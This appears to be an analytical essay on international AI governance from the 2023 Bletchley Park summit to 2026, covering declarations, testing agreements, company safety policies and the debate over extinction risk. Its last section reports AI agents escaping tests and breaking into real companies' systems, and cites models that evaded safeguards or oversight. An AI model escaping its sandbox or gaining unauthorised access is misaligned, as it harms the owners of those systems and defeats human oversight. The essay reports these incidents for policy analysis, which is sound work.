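Most of the declaration's verbs record opinions. The governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "note". The strongest verb is "resolve", which they used four times. They resolved to:

- work together towards safe AI through existing forums and other initiatives;
- intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries;
- support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety;
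- sustain a global dialogue on AI.

The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI. Each country would also develop its own policies in response, which might include tests and more transparency from companies. The governments promised to act on the risks only "as appropriate". The declaration mentions the hope of meeting again in 2024 but has no other deadline, no budget and no threshold for danger, so it would be difficult to show that a government had broken it.

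The governments wrote that companies have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make powerful systems safe, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Perrigo reports that officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

According to the UK government's summary, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments might presume some models dangerous until proven safe, or test models early in training. Another proposal would limit how often a system could fail or surprise its users. The participants left all of these ideas for later summits.

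### The plan for testing models

The testing agreement came from Sunak's meeting on the second day. The EU and ten countries joined: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

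Sunak called the testing agreement a landmark deal to work together on testing new models before companies released them. The wording of the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is weaker. The participants agreed that tests should look for harmful capabilities before and after release, especially those that affect national security and public safety. But governments "plan" to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances, and "will plan to" collaborate and share results. They also recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place, which a government could do by letting a private body run them.

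The statement sets no penalty for a company that withholds a model from testers, and no rule for what should happen when a model fails a test. If testers found that a model gave working advice on making a toxin, the statement would give them no power to delay its release.

Each government would be responsible for testing the models that companies developed in its own country, and would share the results with countries where those models were to be released if it could do so safely. Eight of the ten companies were American, so most of the responsibility fell to the US government. Kenya, which had joined the declaration but not the testing plan, would have to rely on whatever results other governments chose to share.

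Perrigo points out that Sunak did not explain how the deal differed from the early access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain in June. The clearest difference is that more companies and governments took part. According to the UK government's summary, the companies also agreed to support independent testing of their next models. That promise was public, so journalists and officials could later hold the companies to it.

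### Safety policies from the companies

Before the summit, Britain asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One area was responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. For example, the company might promise to delay any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until working safeguards were in place.

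Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The chair's summary also lists Inflection AI. Britain published its own guide to good practice alongside them and said that following it was optional.

Donelan's roundtable discussed these policies at the summit. The UK government's summary records progress, but also the view that the policies had to develop further within "months, not years" and could not replace standards set by governments. Publishing the policies made the companies easier to compare, because readers could see which of them had said in advance what would make them stop.

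### China inside the declaration and outside the tests

China's acceptance of the declaration was the summit's main diplomatic success. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said no agreement with it was possible. "Both were wrong," he said. The declaration proves the second group wrong, but it is weaker evidence against the first because China gave up very little by joining.

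Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in July, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. His group concluded that the promised benefits did not justify rushing safety tests. It also warned that a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model once anyone can download it.

China had arrived with its own programme. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on 17 and 18 October, two weeks before the summit, and China sent it to Guterres a few days later, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks countries to emphasise development and security equally. It also calls for a system of tests based on levels of risk, as the state-run Global Times reported.

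Britain could agree with much of this. The more pointed part was about who would make the rules. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes a demand for "equal rights" to develop AI regardless of a country's "size, strength or social system", and opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress. Zhang Jun had made a similar complaint in the Security Council in July.

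The declaration was compatible with these views. It allowed countries to classify risks according to their national circumstances and to take different approaches, and it called for helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. These clauses also suited India, Brazil and the United States, so they do not prove that China shaped the text.

The testing plan was closer to what the Chinese initiative opposed. The Chinese government did not take part in it, and neither did Alibaba or Tencent, which were both on the summit's guest list. The British organisers had intended this from the start. Another 17 countries that accepted the declaration were outside the plan, but they had few frontier developers, while China had several. The first international arrangement for testing frontier models therefore did not cover Chinese ones.

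### Further summits and Bengio's report

The governments agreed that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit about a year after Bletchley Park. Before the virtual summit, an international group of scientists would report on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed.

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, with advice from a panel of experts nominated by the participating countries. Sunak compared the idea to the IPCC. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the scientists would summarise existing research without doing new studies or recommending policies. This made the project acceptable to governments that disagreed about regulation, including China's.

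An interim edition of the report came out in May 2024. According to The Logic, the report's message was that the field was moving very fast in an unclear direction. The UK government (2024) added a disclaimer that the report did not represent the views of any government that had supported it. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the summaries later.

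The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 100 experts. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, meaning wider effects on society. According to WSLS (2025), Bengio said the experts disagreed about when AI would surpass people across many tasks and what would happen then. The *International AI safety report* (2025) concluded that AI could develop in very different ways and that much would depend on what societies and governments did.

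The 2026 edition reported growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The experts still disagreed about whether loss of control could lead to extinction, but they identified the abilities, tendencies and access that loss of control would require. Governments can look for evidence of each without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

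## Did warnings of extinction crowd out present harms or serve AI companies?

Many people who studied AI's effects on society disliked how much attention governments gave to the risk of extinction in 2023. Some argued that it diverted money and legislation from people whom AI was already harming. Others suspected AI companies of encouraging the fear for their own benefit. Trade unions complained that Britain had kept them out of the Bletchley Park summit. A few campaigners instead complained that governments had accepted the warning and then done very little about it.

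### The case that extinction was a distraction

In August 2023, Scientific American published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender. They cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They dismissed much of AI companies' research on their own models as "junk science" that outsiders could not reproduce, and said people who feared extinction relied on it.

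Bender, Margaret Mitchell and two of their co-authors had already objected that March to the pause letter, which cited their paper. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames AI's harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

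The crowding-out argument is strongest when it concerns political attention, because a parliament passes few laws on technology and a regulator has a limited staff. If ten officials spend six months on how a model might help someone make a virus, they can't spend those months on software that unfairly rejects job applicants.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object on philosophical grounds to calculations like Bostrom's, which count so many future lives that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh any law against discrimination. An official who accepted this reasoning would deliberately neglect present harms, but the governments of 2023 did not justify their policies this way.

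Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied that present and catastrophic harms from AI often have the same causes. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes a program that was meant to allocate health care by need but used past spending as a stand-in. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the program discriminated against them. The developers had failed to make a system do what they intended, and the same failure in a far more capable system could be catastrophic.

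Brauner and Chan wanted independent audits, more public control over computing power and more public money for research outside industry. An auditor with access to a model could check it for both racial bias and knowledge of weapons. Their reply is less convincing about budgets, because a virologist hired to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons is not much help in checking a hiring program for bias. They accepted that work on the two kinds of harm sometimes differs.

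*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) also rejects the division into two camps, and points out that "near term" is a poor name for problems like discrimination because they will be around for the foreseeable future. Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, came to believe that people worried about losing control of AI had to support those warning of immediate harms if they wanted safety standards in place (GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023)).

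### Did the public become less worried about present harms?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

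Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

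The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with the control group. If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would show clear falls. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the many hypotheses they were testing.

| Rating | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
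| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage.

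Hanna and Bender, however, worried mainly about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happened to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A minister can change a department's priorities even if public opinion stays the same.

### Did laws on present harms slow down?

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of crowding out because most of it concerns present harms. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so the extinction debate began in the middle of the negotiations, but they did not stall. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the bans applied from February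 2025.

In the final weeks, negotiators argued hardest about general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for them, partly to protect European developers. So the newer subject took up negotiators' time, but the EU kept its rules on discrimination.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, by up to sixteen months. It cited late technical standards and the burden on business, not the need to focus on extinction. The duties for general-purpose models had already started on schedule in August 2025, since the original timetable put them first. Someone rejected by a hiring program could still fairly complain about waiting longer for the high-risk rules.

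More American states considered AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, found general AI bills or resolutions in at least 17 states in 2022. For 2024, it counted AI bills in at least 45. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of bill, but the increase is too large to be consistent with a general slowdown in AI legislation.

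The critics' best case is Britain. The government left most present harms out of the summit's main agenda and delayed its response to the white paper consultation because of the summit. In 2025 its AI institute stopped studying bias. By then, however, ministers were emphasising crime and national security, so fear of extinction is not the obvious cause. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes how the House of Lords had also taken up the critics' argument, warning that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

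Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. It is doubtful that the donors would otherwise have funded work on discrimination, since many of them gave because they feared a catastrophe. Public money is a better test of whether safety crowded out present harms. When Sunak's taskforce turned to safety, the shift mostly displaced spending on AI adoption, not work on present harms.

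Warnings of extinction therefore distracted from present harms on Britain's diplomatic agenda in 2023, but not in European law or, as far as anyone has measured, in public opinion.

### What companies stood to gain

A few days before the Bletchley Park summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the social network X to accuse Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning that they were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. He predicted that if their campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

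Altman had given him some grounds for suspicion. In May he had told a US Senate committee that government should consider licensing models above a certain level of capability. If safety tests and legal advice cost $10 million, they would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost of a $10 million one. OpenAI answered that smaller developers would be exempt. But a start-up would keep that exemption only while it stayed small, and established companies have the most reason to fear rivals that are about to catch up.

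Companies could also benefit without any new law, because the warning made them look best qualified to control the technology. Müller and Spielkamp add that distant risks are convenient for companies because their profits are safe if people keep control of AI and no longer matter if people lose it.

LeCun also had an interest in the debate, because his employer, Meta, was giving away the weights of its leading models and a strict licensing system might have stopped this. Brauner and Chan pointed out that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry. This counters the charge that companies invented the warning, but companies can still make use of a sincere warning.

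### What companies did when rules arrived

OpenAI mostly did not welcome strict rules when governments offered them, which counts against the claim that AI companies wanted licences to keep rivals out. On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, Altman said in London that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

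California provided a clearer test in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, so it spared small developers much as OpenAI had suggested. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and exposed them to legal action over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

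The following year Anthropic endorsed a milder Californian bill that mainly required developers to publish their safety practices. The company's position was fairly consistent, though it preferred lighter rules than the danger its chief executive described might seem to require.

In 2026, the White House restricted releases from Anthropic and OpenAI before those of any other company (Fortune, 2026), though both had done more than most to warn governments. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had a successful plan to gain from licensing.

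The evidence better fits a different kind of capture, in which companies gained influence over what was discussed, a place in the discussions and voluntary commitments they could accept, while binding law remained a distant prospect. When the US Senate ended a series of nine closed "insight forums" on AI, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They said that industry dominated the process and that the companies knew the difference between a list of proposals and an enforceable law. This is an interpretation of the companies' motives, but it is consistent with what they obtained.

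In a press release, the UK government presented the testing agreement at Bletchley Park as a step away from leaving safety judgements solely to companies. It was a real step, but the companies still controlled access to their models.

Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* finds no suggestion that he made decisions in office in expectation of the job. It describes his dealings with the company as limited to one roundtable, on 24 May 2023, and possible encounters at large events such as the summit. These findings make a bargain over the job unlikely, but they reveal little about whether he was persuaded without a job offer.

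Some people on the other side of politics accused donors rather than companies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent more than $1 billion, much of it from Open Philanthropy, to manufacture public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a reply from Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction that the donors talk about. Hoes and Gilardi's results support Adelstein's account of what people fear.

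### The argument over the word "frontier"

Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI and attended the summit, wrote in October 2023 that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda". As evidence, he said OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, found in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023) that this was not quite true. The phrase had appeared in China Daily in March 2018, when China's science minister promised more work on "frontier AI-related" problems, and it did not suggest danger.

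The link between "frontier" and danger is much newer, and OpenAI did have a part in it. Nerlich traces the risk-based definition to a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. In September the British government renamed its taskforce and defined frontier AI in nearly the same words as a blog post by three of the paper's authors. Stilgoe was therefore largely right about how the new meaning reached the government, though wrong about who coined the term.

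*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) makes the fullest academic objection to the phrase "frontier AI" and calls on people to reject it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises the criticism that the phrase is hype, because it directs attention to hypothetical dangers instead of actual ones. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) criticises the metaphor. In American history, people used the idea of a frontier to justify seizing land and exploiting those who lived there, and the article warns that the same could easily happen with AI.

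In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues are more concerned with who controls the technology, who decides when and where companies develop it, and who benefits. Testing a model before release does not answer those questions, because even a perfectly safe model could leave a handful of firms with great power over work and information.

Defenders of the term say officials need a name for the most advanced current models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* finds it very helpful for that purpose, but warns that governance should not cover only those models. That seems right. The term does little harm as a technical label, but it does more when a government uses it to decide which victims of AI belong at a meeting on AI safety.

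### Who was invited to Bletchley Park?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the event was a "missed opportunity". The press release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) includes the text. The campaign group Connected by Data wrote it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed.

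Critics of the summit complained that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", while the companies that built frontier systems sought to shape the rules. They wrote that AI already put millions of people at risk of being fired by an algorithm or judged by a lender on their postcode, and they wanted those people to have an equal say. They argued that solving present problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not ask the government to ignore.

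Clifford had explained that the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused. He expected to split the places roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Donelan had held a roundtable with civil society groups beforehand, as the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records. But groups consulted before a meeting have much less influence than those that take part in it.

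The guest list published by the UK government only partly supports the letter. Besides governments and international bodies, it has 46 organisations under academia and civil society and 40 under industry, so companies were not a majority. Two of the letter's signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, were on the list.

About half of the 46 organisations, however, were universities, learned academies or research institutes. Roughly seven, including the Algorithmic Justice League, worked mainly on rights and present harms. About as many, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, were best known for their concern with extreme risks. The list included no trade unions, although the effect of AI on jobs was one of the public's main worries. Kate Bell of the TUC said it should not be "just tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

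Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that executives of medium-sized listed companies were also frustrated to find no way to take part in the summit. Half of the 40 industry guests were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Civil society groups that were admitted used the summit to call for regulation of well-established harms, so their presence did not mean they agreed with the agenda.

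The exclusion was most complete on the second day. The UK government's statement on the testing plan, the summit's most practical agreement, names only governments and ten companies as participants, so no union, rights group or university had a formal part in it. The open letter was therefore right that workers were excluded, but its description of the whole summit as a closed-door event was accurate only for the second day's meeting, which mattered most.

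### Were the measures too weak for the danger?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thought Britain was right to focus on extinction but feared that it would settle for promises. In *Taking control*, which he wrote shortly before the summit, he set out three possible results. An "excellent" result would include firm limits on how large AI systems could grow. An "adequate" one would require every participant to acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to such limits. Voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves would be "insufficient".

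The summit failed by that standard because the governments did not acknowledge the extinction risk or agree to any limit, and the companies wrote their own safety policies.

Miotti objected mainly to where those policies put the burden of proof. In most dangerous industries, a company must show that its product is safe before it goes ahead. Under a scaling policy, the company may continue until a test finds something dangerous. Nobody had a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them, so the tests were quite likely to miss one, and development would then continue. Anthropic's policy did promise a pause if its safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic had written the policy, would judge its own compliance, and could make an exception if it thought a competitor was being reckless.

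He proposed a ban on training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations outside a single international laboratory. Biden's order set a threshold a hundred times higher, and only required companies to report models above it. Ten thousand A100 chips could reach the proposed limit in under four days, and Miotti thought a model at that limit would be about the size of ChatGPT. Governments would have had to forbid companies to repeat training runs they had already done, and the United States and China would have had to share a laboratory. No government offered anything like this.

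The plan was unrealistic, but the complaint behind it is harder to dismiss. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. If such a disaster killed everyone now alive, the expected loss would be 400 million lives, and Britain's £100 million taskforce would amount to 25 pence per expected death. Müller and Spielkamp would object, with some reason, that a survey answer is a personal judgement, not a measured frequency. But even if the probability were a hundredth of that, Britain would be spending £25 per expected death, far less than governments routinely spend to prevent a road death.

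Leslie and colleagues, who take the opposite side of the argument, also found the results of 2023 "vastly out of sync" with the rhetoric. Sunak wanted to understand the technology before making laws, which was a good reason to start with tests, but it doesn't explain why the governments at Bletchley Park set no date for deciding what to do if a model failed one.

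## Did the emphasis on catastrophic risk last?

Of the main declarations governments have made about AI since 2019, only the Bletchley Declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm. Governments used milder language at their next summit, in Seoul, and said almost nothing about extreme risks at the two after that. Some of the concern returned in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke into real companies' computers.

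### What the official texts mention

The table compares the main international texts on civilian AI from May 2019 to November 2026, leaving out UN General Assembly resolutions. Words in quotation marks are the closest a text comes to addressing catastrophic risk.

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction | Who agreed | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | No | No | No | 42 countries, then the G20 | No |
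| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | No | No | No | UNESCO's member states | No |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "An entire city" | Only self-replication | Yes | G7 | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | "Issues of control" | No, but biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | No | No | No | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Yes | Chemical and biological | 27 countries and the EU | No |
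| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | No | No | No | 9 countries and the EU at first | Yes, once ratified |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | No | No | More than 50 countries | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | 87 countries and the EU at first | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | "Serious risks" | Yes, in effect | No | 20 countries and the European Commission | No |
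| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Large-scale damages" | Yes | Yes | 9 countries and 9 companies | No |

The only treaty in the table, the Council of Europe's, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Apart from the European Union's own laws, governments have not made a binding international commitment on catastrophic AI risk.

Since Bletchley Park, the two texts in the table with the most supporters have been the Paris summit statement and the New Delhi Declaration, and neither covers extreme dangers. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which does, had the support of 27 countries, and the two later texts that cover them had fewer. This is partly because India wanted as many countries as possible to endorse its declaration, while the Paris Call came out of a single day's meeting. But the subject probably matters too. In the same week as the Paris Call, dozens of countries signed a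 French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

Speeches at the UN are a less useful measure. The number of leaders raising concerns about AI there rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, but these figures don't cover the years around 2023, and they include any concern, from lost jobs to extinction.

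### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" in the Seoul Declaration. The agenda was already broader than at Bletchley Park, where Britain had organised the summit around safety alone.

Ministers met on the second day and described the dangers more specifically than anyone had at Bletchley Park. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. The first is giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The second is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself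 without permission.

The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had also accepted the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the list of countries that joined, which adds Mexico and New Zealand.

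Sixteen companies made a parallel set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all the leading American developers, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring its risk below the thresholds.

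Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if more than 10% of novices can use it to complete a laboratory procedure similar to making a pathogen. In a test, 18 of 100 novices succeed. The company adds safeguards and repeats the test, and this time 7 succeed, so it may release the model. If the number had stayed at 18 whatever the company tried, it would have had to stop.

The G7's Hiroshima code had not asked developers to set such a limit. But the companies at Seoul chose their own thresholds, with advice from their governments only "as appropriate". A less cautious developer could have set the limit at 20% and released the same model without new safeguards. Companies could also revise their approach if they published their reasons.

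The summits continued roughly every six to twelve months, but they turned to other subjects. In 2024, it had been reasonable to think that a lasting system was taking shape. The leaders at Seoul wanted an international network of bodies like the AI safety institutes. In September, Belfield expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate the testing of frontier models, guided by the scientific report that Bengio chaired.

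### Paris and New Delhi

France called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Krishnamurthy (2025) reports in *AI Action Summit* that AI's energy demands featured in the discussions while its risks were sidelined. The statement mentions the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits approvingly but does not contain the proposals on thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready.

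China, India and more than 50 other countries signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, though some observers suspected that Britain's real motive was to please Trump.

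India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) credits it with a "$200 billion boost". The declaration is mostly about helping countries get computing resources, skills and affordable AI. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety".

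The declaration comes closest to the concerns of 2023 in a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", where the participants say it is important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". They recommend industry-led measures and a shared collection of technical tools. A government could work on the risk of biological weapons under that heading, but the participants don't ask any government to do so.

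The United States and Britain both endorsed this text, as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. Governments that agree on little else could accept the text because it committed them to very little.

### Why did the subject fade?

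Changes of government are the most obvious explanation. Britain elected a Labour government in July 2024, and Trump returned to office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who wrote the same month that Britain should lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". He seems to have thought Britain had already achieved safety.

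But the agenda had begun to broaden at Seoul, when Sunak and Biden were still in office. A new government also cannot explain why France took a different direction in 2025, because Macron had been president since 2017. Changes of government are a much better explanation for why Britain and the United States did not defend the old agenda.

Economic competition probably mattered more to the hosts. A country that wants to attract data centres and start-ups gains little from a meeting about how dangerous AI might be. The same motive was still strong in the summer of 2026, when the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A few weeks later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation.

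Governments may want both more AI and more control over it, so competition does not have to push safety off the agenda. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined an American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains in June, and in September their leaders signed a call for mandatory safety tests.

Some people also say that officials grew weary of warnings. This is plausible, since developers kept releasing new models after 2023 without a disaster, and warnings that catastrophe might be close become less persuasive when they are repeated and nothing happens. But officials seldom write down that they are tired of a subject, so most of the evidence for this explanation is that they said less about catastrophic risk, which is what it is supposed to explain.

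The best explanation for the change in the declarations is who hosted and attended the summits. Each host chose the subject, and no host after Bletchley Park kept the word "safety" in the title. The series also grew from 28 countries to at least 87, and most of the new participants had no frontier developers to regulate, so they had good reason to care more about access to AI.

The UN's consultations before its July 2026 dialogue support this explanation. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So when a summit includes more governments, its agenda will probably move towards development unless the host resists, as Britain did by keeping its guest list short.

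### What brought it back in 2026

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos quickly changed policy in Washington in the spring of 2026, but it had much less effect on governments' joint statements. In June, G7 leaders met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at Évian in France. They discussed sharing information about incidents, but their main AI declaration was on protecting children. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

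In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google then confirmed similar incidents.

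Nobody died, and the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But the incidents are better evidence about loss of control than governments had at Bletchley Park, where British officials reported that AI agents often got stuck in loops. The incidents also showed that a model can do harm before a company releases it.

AI company employees and executives also raised the alarm, publishing "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports that more than 1,100 of them wanted an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks grew beyond what people could oversee. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* puts the number at over 1,300 and quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems did most of the work of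 improving AI, people might have too little time to notice and correct a dangerous change.

Other groups made similar appeals. Earlier that month, Nobel laureates meeting in Rome had called for slowing the AI race. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). In September, the American state legislators behind three frontier AI laws said the hacking should be "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

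Norway and Finland led the governments' response, a joint appeal issued on 21 September, two days before the Security Council discussed loss of control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have sufficient access, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

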